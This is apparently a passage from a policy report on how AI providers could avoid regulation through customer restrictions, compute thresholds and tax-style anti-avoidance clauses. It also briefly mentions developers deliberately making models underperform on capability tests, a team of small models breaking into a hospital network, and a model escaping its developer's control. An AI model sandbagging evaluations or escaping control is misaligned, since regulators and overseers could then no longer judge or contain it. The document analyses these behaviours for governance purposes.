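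Since 2000, the engineer's company has had to pay roughly the same taxes as an employer if the engineer would have been an employee without the company. At first the company itself decided whether this rule applied, just as AI providers classify their own systems, and it paid more tax if the rule did. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), later estimated that only about 10% of the companies that should have applied the rules did so.

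In April 2017 the government gave public bodies the decision on whether a worker they hired through a company was effectively an employee. If they decide that the worker is, whoever pays the worker's company must deduct tax first. HMRC estimated that the change raised an extra £550 million in income tax and social security contributions in its first 12 months. The net gain was presumably smaller, because the workers' companies would have paid less corporation tax.

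For the next four years the rule depended on the type of client. An engineer who moved from a public hospital to a private one could again decide their own status. HMRC expected non-compliance outside the public sector to cost £1.3 billion a year by 2023–24 if nothing changed. In April 2021 the government extended the reform to medium-sized and large private clients. Small private clients are still exempt, so a contractor can keep control of the decision by working for one.

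The official estimates are less certain than the results from Pakistan because they depend on HMRC's assumptions about what contractors would have paid otherwise. But the test for employment was the same before and after 2017, so if the estimates are even roughly right, who applies a test can matter a great deal.

The reform worked partly because a client that doesn't take reasonable care over the decision can become liable for the tax. That risk also made some clients too cautious. Several large banks stopped hiring any contractors who worked through their own companies, which must have excluded some who were genuinely self-employed.

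Giving the decision to the customer might not work as well for AI. An airline that wants a cheap scoring tool has much the same interest as the provider in keeping it out of the high-risk category. The customer would need some liability of its own, or someone independent of both would have to decide.

### What these cases can tell an AI regulator

The Pakistani studies count everyone near the line, including those who did nothing. Case histories are biased because people write them about schemes that became large or notorious, and have little reason to record, for example, a bank that considered a SILO and declined. The nonbank bank and leased train cases show how firms get around a rule and how lawmakers respond, but they are a poor guide to how many firms will try.

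Bunching would be hard to use on AI customers, however. Income varies smoothly, so a spike at a boundary stands out, but customers fall into distinct types, such as border forces and airlines, with no continuous range between them in which to look for a gap. As in the CFD case, switching categories is also easier than it would be in AI, because a Pakistani company only has to change a few figures in a tax return. The size of the response in tax therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the response in AI, and none of this research observed an AI provider.

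The research designs may be more useful than the numbers. Acharya and colleagues compared two guarantees that were nearly the same except in how much capital they saved. A researcher could make the same kind of comparison between AI products whose duties depend on the customer, such as border-control tools, and products that are high-risk whoever buys them, such as recruitment software. If providers start excluding customers mainly from the first group as December 2027 approaches, the law is a likely cause. If exclusions become equally common in both groups, providers probably have some other reason, such as fear of lawsuits.

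## Capability triggers: attaching duties to the model

A provider can't shed duties by changing its customers if the duties come with the AI model itself. Under a capability trigger, the duties apply once a model passes a threshold for ability or for the computing power used to build it. The EU and California already regulate the most advanced general-purpose models this way, and New York will from January 2027.

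These laws rely mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the reasons. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with ability, and it is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares small developers. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once training is under way.

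### The European presumption

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, sets out two ways a model can enter this class. It may have high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or the European Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations in total.

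Compute is therefore a shortcut, and the Act allows corrections in both directions. A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities don't present systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below it, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce them:

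- the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results, adaptability to new tasks, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access
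- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria make the test depend partly on users again. To stay below 10,000 business customers, a provider with 9,900 could stop accepting new ones, or sell through a reseller that registers once and serves thousands of firms. It would gain little, because passing 10,000 creates a presumption only about the model's reach. The European Commission could still designate the model on other grounds, and has explained that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The business-customer criterion also counts all customers equally, so a bank and a police force each add one to the total.

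The two corrections probably won't work equally well. A provider has every reason to point out that a model over the threshold is harmless, but no reason to point out that a model under it is dangerous, so someone else has to find the dangerous ones. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to start in August 2026.

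In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and put off work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

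The threshold of 10^25 operations, a figure from 2023, is now too low if the aim is to supervise only the leading models, because it catches too many others. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, would have no reason to raise it and might want to lower it. Developers have learned to get more ability out of each operation, so a model trained with 10^25 operations today can probably do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023. Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, which favours the aim of supervising only the leading models.

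### California and New York

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), combines a test for the model with a test for the company. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. A developer that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

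All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only the large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that meets the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold therefore still has some duties. In this respect, the law is a little like the ladder that Goodhart prefers to a single trigger in banking.

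New York's RAISE Act will use the same two thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The first version measured a developer's size by its total spending on computing for frontier models, which had to exceed $100 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test.

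The two tests can classify the same developer differently. Suppose a laboratory has spent $2 billion of investors' money on training but earns only $50 million a year because it has hardly any products. It would have been a large developer under the first version but isn't under the amended one, although its model may be as dangerous as a rival's. The revenue test spares firms that can't easily afford compliance, but a firm that can pay for such a training run can presumably also pay someone to write a safety framework.

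California at least requires its Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### A model near the line

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

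C ≈ 6 × N × D

A hypothetical model has 400 billion parameters and is trained on 35 trillion tokens of text. Its main training run, called pretraining, takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 operations, which is more than eight times the EU threshold but below the American one.

Developers then improve the model with further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. SB 53 counts the compute used for this training too. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites estimates that further training takes 10% to 20% of all training compute, up from about 1% when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds. California's law wouldn't apply to the hypothetical model at 10%, when its total is 9.3 × 10^25, but would apply at 20%, when its total is 10.5 × 10^25.

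The answer can also depend on what counts as training. Suppose the further training took 10%, but the developer had also used a larger model, with a trillion parameters, to write 4 trillion of the tokens. Producing text takes about two operations per parameter and token, so this adds 0.8 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to just over 10^26. SB 53 doesn't mention text generated by other models. The developer could argue that generating text is separate from training on it, while an official could reply that the model still learned from the results of that computing.

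Ball and Ramakrishnan list more questions of this kind. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so a rule has to specify whether the lost work counts. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the computing it does for customers might count as training. They think these questions can be answered, but each has several defensible answers, and two states that adopt the same wording could choose different ones.

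A developer that wanted to be sure of staying below the threshold could train a bit less. With 30 trillion tokens, the hypothetical model stays below 10^26 even if further training takes 20% of the total, and it would probably be only slightly worse. The threshold is another notch like the one in tax law. Because compute varies smoothly, unlike types of customer, researchers could look for bunching just under 10^26 if enough developers disclosed their figures.

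### The traveller-scoring tool

The traveller-scoring tool is far below all of these thresholds. Suppose it uses a small neural network with 10 million parameters, trained on a billion pieces of data. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 6 × 10^16 operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the EU figure. It also does only one job, so it isn't a general-purpose model.

If the existing capability triggers were the only AI rules, the company would have no duties whether it sold the tool to border forces or to airlines, so there would be no user-class arbitrage. But a traveller given a biased score would have less protection than under the present Act, which regulates the border version. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because a trigger low enough to cover this tool would also cover spam filters and film recommenders.

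The company might instead build its tool on a large general-purpose model that does pass the threshold. That model's developer would then have the duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks. The developer is unlikely to know which travellers the tool scores or what a guard does with the result, so it would struggle to find out whether the scores discriminate by nationality.

The same goes for many other high-risk uses that the European Commission lists, such as marking exams, sorting CVs and scoring borrowers. Banks scored borrowers with simple statistics long before large models existed. Most of the danger arises because someone with power over a person's job or loan relies on the output. The EU therefore keeps its list of uses alongside the compute threshold, which leaves the list open to user-class arbitrage.

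### How well compute still tracks ability

CSET's case for compute applies to models of a given type, and the dominant type changed soon after lawmakers set their thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model outperformed other leading models in mathematics and programming, and it did better the longer it worked on a question. It used this computing after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that nearly all other leading developers soon copied the approach.

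The smaller versions are even harder to cover with a threshold. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and programming within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the earlier o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below 10^26. They cite a Microsoft paper that put it at about 100 billion parameters, though that figure could be wrong. At that size, pretraining alone would need about 170 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more text than a developer would likely use.

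Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that developers can no longer rely on ever larger pretraining runs, which has serious consequences for rules that assume they will. So the compute threshold can now miss small models that reason well and, as big training runs become routine, cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

These examples and informed judgements don't measure how much the correlation has weakened. A model trained with 10^26 operations is still much more likely to be dangerous than one trained with 10^20. Compute therefore seems good enough to rule out the many small systems, but too crude to separate two models just above and below the threshold. The EU's approach, in which compute only creates a presumption, suits these limits better than California's and New York's fixed cut-offs.

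### Smaller models, chosen tests and hidden computing

A capability trigger gives a provider a new reason to make its model look smaller or weaker. Yew and colleagues suggest several ways a provider might do this under the AI Act.

One way around the threshold is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The small model can score nearly as well on relevant tests while its own training stays under the threshold. SB 53 addresses the simpler case of fine-tuning an existing model by counting the original training run, so the new version can't pass as a small model. But a distilled model is a separate network, so its developer could argue that they haven't modified an existing model.

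According to Mondaq, the first version of New York's RAISE Act also covered a smaller model with similar capabilities if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contain no such clause. Matching California's definitions makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it removed New York's main safeguard against distillation.

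Developers can also game capability tests. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer might evaluate its model mainly on benchmarks where it looks unremarkable. A developer could also deliberately make a model underperform. A regulator can deal with the first problem by choosing the tests itself, if it has enough skilled staff to keep them up to date.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a related objection to triggers that name dangerous abilities directly. If finding such an ability brings duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. Regulators and the public currently depend on developers for much of what they know about these risks, so the lost information could matter more than the avoided duties. California's SB 243 gives chatbot operators a similar reason not to ask users' ages. Requiring developers to test every model above a modest compute threshold would prevent them from avoiding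 duties by not testing.

Finally, a developer may spread training over many separate devices, some of them outside its control. Yew and colleagues point out that this makes compute very hard to measure and could give the developer a reasonable excuse for not knowing that it had passed the threshold. Developers can have good reasons to train this way, such as keeping hospital records inside each hospital. The method looks less practical for frontier models, which need enormous numbers of chips working closely together.

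### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that frontier AI law should apply to large developers and focus less on individual models. Their sample wording, which uses an illustrative threshold, would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They don't specify the duties, which could range from publishing safety information to the constant supervision that nuclear plants receive.

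One argument for this is that some of the risk doesn't come from any single model. A developer may guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one big model, even though none passes a threshold alone. Or one model may be good at acting independently and another may contain knowledge about pathogens, and the danger arises when the developer connects them.

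SB 53 shows where it would matter whether duties attach to the model or to the whole developer. The law considers the developer's revenue, but its framework duty covers only the developer's frontier models. It encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. If a team of small models at a large company broke into a hospital's network, the company might not have to report it. A rule for the whole developer could require a report regardless of the models' size.

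Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that companies are easier to define than models. A law that requires disclosures for each new model must specify when an updated model becomes a new one, and developers change their models all the time. A law that regulates developers can instead require them to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they have found. Financial regulators often supervise whole firms for a similar reason. A change in how a bank operates can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug normally doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

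A company could try to avoid such a law by splitting up. Three firms that each spend $400 million would all be below the limit, although together they spend $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham division would be easy to spot. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenue together. This defence seems fairly strong, at least against firms with the same owners, but it may be weaker against partners that share research without controlling each other, or against a developer that always keeps its planned spending just under the limit, for example at $990 million.

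The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers with small budgets. If a firm could build a model that helps design a biological weapon for $20 million, a $1 billion trigger would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They maintain that the biggest developers would still need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first. California's legislators similarly noted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day need additional legislation.

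A spending trigger wouldn't cover the traveller-scoring tool either, unless a very large AI developer made it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave such narrow systems out of their proposal. They also argue that use-based laws can burden many ordinary businesses. A 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. That is a good reason to draft a list of uses narrowly, but it doesn't protect a traveller from a biased score.

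### Which harms suit a capability trigger

Capability triggers suit harms that a model could cause in almost anyone's hands, or without anyone directing it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is a reasonable guide. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property, provided the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Vetting customers, as with Anthropic's Mythos, may reduce the risk from weapons but does little about a model that escapes control.

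Capability triggers don't suit harms that depend on who relies on the output and what that person can do to someone else. A border guard can detain a traveller because of a score from a simple formula, while a far more capable model used only to predict staffing needs doesn't put the traveller at that risk. Measuring either system's general ability would reveal little about the danger, so rules for hiring, credit, policing and border control have to refer in some way to the setting in which a system is used.

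A trigger can also depend on one specific ability instead of general power, as California's SB 243 does for companion chatbots. A similar rule might cover any system that can rank individual travellers by the risk they supposedly pose. It would apply to both the airline and border versions, however small the model, so switching customers would no longer remove the duties. But it would also cover an airline that uses the scores only for staffing, even though that use is genuinely narrower.

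## Anti-avoidance clauses: disregarding a restriction made to escape duties

Lawmakers can keep a list of regulated uses and still deal with providers that dodge it. An anti-avoidance clause lets an authority apply a rule as if an arrangement made to escape it didn't exist. These clauses have the longest history in tax law, because tax shelters kept exploiting the gaps between more specific rules.

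### The parts of a clause

A general clause usually needs an arrangement, a benefit, a purpose test, a conflict with the law's aim, and a remedy. In the airline example, the arrangement is the set of contracts that keep border forces out, and the benefit is freedom from the high-risk duties. Neither would be hard to establish, so most disputes would be about the other three parts.

Britain's general anti-abuse rule is in the *Finance Act 2013* (2013). Canada's is in section 245 of the *Income Tax Act* (1985), and Parliament tightened it through the *Fall Economic Statement Implementation Act, 2023* (2024). Australia's rule, known as Part IVA, has its purpose test in section 177D of the *Income Tax Assessment Act 1936* (1936). American courts developed their version, the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court Confirms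 Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025) sets out its two-part test.

| | Britain | Canada since 2024 | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Any scheme or understanding, even an unenforceable one | Any transaction, arrangement or event | Any scheme | Any transaction to which the doctrine is "relevant" |
| Benefit | Lower, later or refunded tax | Lower, later or refunded tax | Lower tax than under a reasonable alternative | Any income tax benefit |
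| Purpose | Tax was a main purpose | Tax was a main purpose | Tax was the dominant purpose | No substantial purpose apart from federal income tax |
| Conflict with the law's aim | Nobody could reasonably call it a reasonable course of action | Misuse or abuse of the tax provisions | No separate test | No separate test, but a deal also fails if it doesn't meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position |
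| Remedy | A just and reasonable adjustment, plus a penalty of 60% of the tax advantage | Loss of the benefit, plus a penalty of 25% of it | The tax commissioner may cancel the benefit | Loss of the benefit, plus a penalty of up to 40% |

### Judging purpose from the outside

According to Pagone's *Australian Tax Avoidance* (2017), the court applying the Australian rule draws a conclusion about purpose from eight matters, which include the timing of the scheme, its form and substance, and how it changed the finances of the people involved. The taxpayer's own account of their motives isn't among them, so two taxpayers who do the same thing should get the same result even if their motives differ.

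A deal can fail this test even if it makes commercial sense. The company Spotless put A$40 million on deposit in the Cook Islands at an interest rate about 4% below Australian rates, because the foreign interest was exempt from Australian tax. A simple deposit would probably have been acceptable. But Spotless also obtained a letter of credit payable at a bank branch in Melbourne, which protected it against losing money abroad. The High Court of Australia found that tax was the dominant purpose, although the deposit was real and earned interest.

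The same court, the High Court of Australia, reached a similar conclusion in *Commissioner of Taxation v Hart*. A couple had split one loan between their home, where interest wasn't deductible, and an investment property, where it was. All their repayments went to the home part first, so the deductible interest kept growing. The couple really did borrow the money and buy property with it, but only the tax rules explained why they had borrowed in that way.

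Under the Australian approach, a genuine sale to an airline wouldn't be a complete defence. An authority could ask why the company sold the tool that way, for instance why it dropped border forces as users weeks before the duties began without changing the software.

Objective tests can still require fine distinctions. Johnson Winter Slattery (2023), an Australian law firm, describes a case in which a family trust used similar schemes in 2012 and 2013. The Full Federal Court could not find a dominant tax purpose in 2012 because that year's scheme had emerged from "evolving" circumstances. A provider that gradually came to sell only to airlines might similarly fare better under such a test than one that had planned to.

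Whether a clause applies also depends on how strong the avoidance motive must be. Suppose the company chose airlines mainly because they pay faster than governments, but escaping the duties was also an important reason. A clause that applies only when avoidance is the "dominant purpose" would not cover this choice, but one that applies when avoidance is "one of the main purposes" would. Canada adopted the "one of the main purposes" test for tax avoidance in 2024. Before that, a transaction was safe if the taxpayer had undertaken it primarily for genuine purposes other than tax.

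### Deciding which avoidance is acceptable

Purpose can't be the only test, because governments often want people to respond to tax incentives. Someone who gives to charity partly for the deduction is doing what the legislature wanted. Pagone also points out that an anti-avoidance rule cancels a benefit that the ordinary rules, correctly applied, have granted. The rule therefore needs a way to identify benefits the legislature didn't mean to give.

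Canadian courts look for a conflict between the avoidance and the purpose of the specific provisions. In a 2005 case, the Supreme Court of Canada let a lender keep its deductions for trailers it had bought and leased back, explaining that the lack of a non-tax purpose does not by itself make avoidance abusive.

A later Canadian case is closer to user-class arbitrage. A company in Canada can set old losses against new profits, but generally not after someone else has taken control of the company. An investor wanted to use the losses of a company called Deans Knight, so it negotiated most of the practical power over the company without acquiring a majority of the votes. The Tax Court found avoidance but no abuse. The Court of Appeal found abuse, and the Supreme Court of Canada (2023) agreed, because the investor had achieved the result that the limit on losses was meant to prevent. An AI provider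 might do something similar if it gave a border force the practical use of a tool without making the force a customer.

Britain's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) protects taxpayers with a test called double reasonableness. A scheme is abusive only if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action, so the taxpayer wins if reasonable people could disagree. Hatjantonas (2012), in *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test*, traces the idea to a 2011 report by the barrister Graham Aaronson, who proposed asking whether the taxpayer had reasonably exercised the choices that the tax Acts offer. The enacted test also takes into account contrived steps and attempts to exploit shortcomings in the law. In its first published opinion, in 2017, the rule's advisory panel found against a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion.

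The American doctrine has no clear equivalent, and U.S. courts now disagree about when it applies. Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, used a series of steps called Project Soy to exploit a gap in the 2017 tax reform and then claimed a $110 million refund, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberty Global $110 Million Tax Plan Fails Substance Test* (2026). A divided appeals court rejected the claim in April 2026, holding that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers seek a benefit that Congress didn't intend. The Tax Court had held in *Patel* (2025) that judges must separately decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two-part test.

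The full Tenth Circuit declined in August to rehear *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), with three of its twelve judges voting for a rehearing. One of the three, Judge Allison Eid, wrote that the panel's approach left too much to courts and the government. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* (2026) also criticises the April ruling for giving no meaningful guidance. An AI clause that depended only on whether legislators intended a provider to escape its duties would probably draw the same criticism.

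### Evidence that the clauses deter anyone

Most of the evidence on whether these rules reduce avoidance is expert opinion. Geoffrey Loomer, a Canadian tax law academic, told a parliamentary committee that Canada's rule is notoriously difficult to apply and that academic commentators generally think it hasn't achieved its purpose. He described the 2024 changes as a step in the right direction but said it was too early to judge their effects (openparliament.ca). Advisor.ca's *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* reports that few cases have tested the new rules because taxpayers and their advisers don't want to be first. This suggests that the rules deter some avoidance, but there may also be few cases because they take years to reach court.

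To settle the question, a researcher would need to compare behaviour before and after a rule changed, as Waseem did with Pakistan's minimum tax. Counting cases wouldn't be enough, since a clause that deterred all avoidance would produce none.

Loomer's argument for the new penalty fits the earlier model well. Without a penalty, a taxpayer who loses pays only the tax they would have owed anyway, plus interest, so they may as well try. In the worked example with leakage of 0.7, the authority had to succeed 25% of the time if the company risked only the compliance costs it had tried to save. A Canadian-style penalty of 25% raises the company's potential loss from 4 to 5 and lowers the required success rate to 20%, while a British-style penalty of 60% lowers it to about 16%. At leakage of 0.9, the required rate is still 60% under the Canadian penalty and 47% under the British one, and few authorities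 catch that many schemes.

### Narrower clauses for swaps and consumer loans

Some regulators have anti-avoidance clauses that protect one set of rules. After the 2008 crisis, Congress regulated swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments tied to something like an interest rate. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission treats a contract as a swap, whatever its label, if someone wilfully structured it to evade the rules. The agency explained in 2012 that a structure chosen solely for a legitimate business purpose wouldn't count as wilful evasion. A separate rule prohibits wilful evasion through activities abroad.

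The agency used that second rule in its 2023 case against Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that officially barred American customers. It alleged that Binance had arranged the leakage itself by telling valuable American customers to disguise their location and open accounts through foreign shell companies. Binance settled the case for $2.7 billion, so no trial tested the limits of the evasion rule. The word "wilfully" also makes both rules hard to use against a company that doesn't look at what its customers do.

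Australian consumer credit law deals with that problem better. Its protections cover loans to individuals mainly for personal purposes, but not most business loans, so a lender can escape them by having borrowers say they are in business. In a dispute, the court presumes that the law covers the loan unless someone proves otherwise. A signed declaration of business purpose normally takes the loan outside these protections, but it has no effect if the lender knew, or would have learned from reasonable inquiries, that the loan was really for personal use.

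The same approach would work for AI customers. A provider could rely on an airline's statement that it uses a tool only for its own purposes, but not if the airline had asked for the scores in the file format that border forces use. Unlike a chatbot operator under California's SB 243, the provider would gain nothing by not asking questions.

Lenders have tried other routes around the Australian rules. In one scheme, borrowers bought diamonds on credit from one company and immediately sold them to another for cash. The securities regulator sued the Fast Access Finance companies behind the scheme, and in 2015 the Federal Court treated the deals as loans under the ordinary definition of credit. In 2022 Parliament banned schemes to avoid the rules on small loans and consumer leases, with presumptions that shift the burden to the defendant for certain kinds of scheme.

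### What the AI Act already has

Article 80 is the closest thing the EU AI Act has to an anti-avoidance clause. If a market surveillance authority suspects that a provider has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk, it can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. If it finds that the provider misclassified the system to circumvent the requirements, the provider faces a fine.

But this procedure covers only providers that relied on the Article 6(3) filter, which exempts some listed systems. A company that sells its traveller-scoring tool only to airlines claims that the tool isn't on the list, so it never needs the filter. Article 80 doesn't cover this, the main form of user-class arbitrage. An authority could still decide under its ordinary powers that the airline restriction was fictitious and the tool's real purpose was border control. That would be harder if the restriction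 was real but the risk remained.

Recital 22 mentions circumvention directly, but only across borders. It says the Act should apply to foreign providers and deployers if they intend a system's output for use in the EU. This would stop the company from running the tool in another country and sending the scores to a European border force. The recital doesn't help when everyone is in the EU and only the type of customer has changed. Yew and colleagues suggest it might also fail to cover a firm that has a person abroad make the final decision.

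Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* reports that some providers of general-purpose systems have already responded to the Act by adding licence terms that forbid high-risk uses, although these terms restrict uses rather than types of customer. Barry Scannell, a lawyer quoted in the article, calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb", because one employee who screens CVs with a forbidden tool might turn their employer into a provider. Fines for breaching a high-risk provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

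Article 25 ensures that someone is responsible when a customer misuses a product. But an airline that uses the tool exactly as the provider describes hasn't changed the tool's purpose. A border force that receives scores from the airline may never touch the system, so it isn't clear that the border force has repurposed anything. Where the article does apply, it moves the duties away from the company that wrote the restriction.

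The Court of Justice also recognises a general principle against abuse of EU law. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company exported potato products to Switzerland, collected EU export subsidies, and brought the goods straight back. The court held that the company could lose the subsidies if the purpose of the rules had not been achieved and the company had artificially created the conditions for payment. The principle might apply to a sham airline contract, but it would be a bold step to use it to impose a full set of product-safety duties that the Act doesn't mention for that case.

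### A model clause and the airline case

A clause on user restrictions could combine the Canadian purpose test with the Australian rule on declarations:

1. This Article applies where a provider limits who may buy or use an AI system, and the system would be high-risk without that limit.
2. The market surveillance authority may treat the system as high-risk despite the limit if (a) the circumstances show that avoiding the high-risk duties was one of the main purposes of the limit, and (b) the system still poses a substantial part of the risk that those duties address, whether the remaining users cause it or pass the output to others.
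3. The authority shall presume (a) if the provider knew, or would have known after reasonable inquiries, that excluded users still obtained the system or its output on a substantial scale. The provider may prove otherwise.
4. The duties apply from a date that the authority sets. The authority may fine the provider for the earlier period only if the provider had not reported the limit, and published guidance or an earlier decision already covered a similar one.

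Suppose the company tests its tool with a border force in 2026. In October 2027, two months before the duties start, it ends the trial and offers the same tool only to airlines. Paragraph 1 applies because the tool would be high-risk if the company still intended it for border forces.

If the airlines use the scores only to plan staffing, condition (b) fails and the clause has no effect, however eager the company was to avoid the duties. This protects genuine narrowing even when the motive is purely to save money.

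If the airlines refuse to board passengers with high scores, the authority has to consider both conditions. The date of the change and the unchanged software suggest that avoidance was a main purpose. The company could respond with evidence that airlines had been asking for the tool for years. On condition (b), the authority would probably argue that discrimination and lost chances to seek asylum are a substantial part of the original risk, even without the power to detain.

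The authority's case is strongest if airlines pass the scores to border guards. Once the company knows this, or could have found out by asking, it has to prove that avoiding the duties wasn't a main purpose. If it fails, it must meet the high-risk duties from the date the authority sets, and the airlines become deployers of a high-risk system.

The clause would not cover a second company that had sold an identical tool to airlines since 2020 and never thought about border forces. Because that company was not trying to avoid the duties, it would not have to meet them, even though the airlines' passengers would face the same risk. An anti-avoidance clause protects a rule against deliberate avoidance, but it can't fix a category that was too narrow to begin with.

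### Objections and replies

Purpose will often be hard to prove, because a choice of customers nearly always has some commercial explanation. Objective tests and presumptions help, but legislators have been wary of presumptions. Canada first proposed to presume abuse whenever a transaction significantly lacked economic substance, according to Investment Executive. Under the final law, a lack of substance only "tends to indicate" abuse. The presumption in the model clause is narrower and seems easier to defend, since it depends on facts about customers that the provider is well placed to discover. Britain still requires the tax authority to prove abuse. That is fairer to taxpayers, but the same burden would seriously hamper an AI regulator with no access to the provider's contracts.

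A clause might also discourage restrictions that make products safer. A small company that wants to sell only to airlines for staffing could decide the legal risk isn't worth it, or sell to everyone because a restriction looks suspicious. Yew and colleagues note that exploitable loopholes sometimes lead to socially beneficial innovation. Condition (b) should reassure most honest providers, and an advance ruling could reassure the rest. Tax authorities in Canada and Australia already give binding rulings on planned transactions. An AI authority could do the same for planned restrictions, but a ruling would have to lapse if leakage turned out much higher than the provider predicted.

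Penalties raise a more serious problem, because people should be able to tell in advance what the law will punish. The National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* complains that the American tax authority's approach amounts to "I know it when I see it". The Court of Justice held in *Emsland-Stärke* that taking back an improperly obtained advantage isn't a penalty, and that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The model clause therefore applies the duties from a future date and allows fines only in cases that earlier guidance or decisions covered.

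Canada has taken a partly similar approach. Its penalty doesn't apply if the taxpayer disclosed the transaction, or reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about a nearly identical one. In December 2024 the Canadian tax agency published examples of schemes it would challenge, such as creating artificial capital losses, according to Miller Thomson's *New guidance from the CRA*. Before December 2027, the European Commission could similarly publish examples of user restrictions it considers abusive. Providers would learn where the limits are, and a few would presumably design restrictions to stay just outside the examples.

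All this would take staff that AI authorities may not have. Disclosure moves some of the work to providers, especially if they face consequences for hiding a restriction. Canada gives its tax agency three more years to reopen a case that the taxpayer didn't disclose, according to the Library of Parliament's *Bill C-59*. Yew and colleagues suggest that independent third parties carry out risk assessments. This would add expertise, but it would also raise compliance costs and so strengthen the incentive to avoid the category.

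Britain's advisory panel also saves effort, because the tax authority can apply one of its opinions to other taxpayers with equivalent arrangements. Courts must take these opinions into account. If ten companies sold traveller-scoring tools under the same kind of airline contract, an AI panel could examine one contract and use the result for all ten. However, the British authority's adjustments have no effect until it has completed the required procedure. A tax authority can wait because it can collect the money later with interest. Later enforcement wouldn't give a passenger back a missed chance to ask for asylum, so an AI authority would need power to impose some of the duties while the panel was still deciding.

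## Principles-based tests: judging the system by its purpose and foreseeable use

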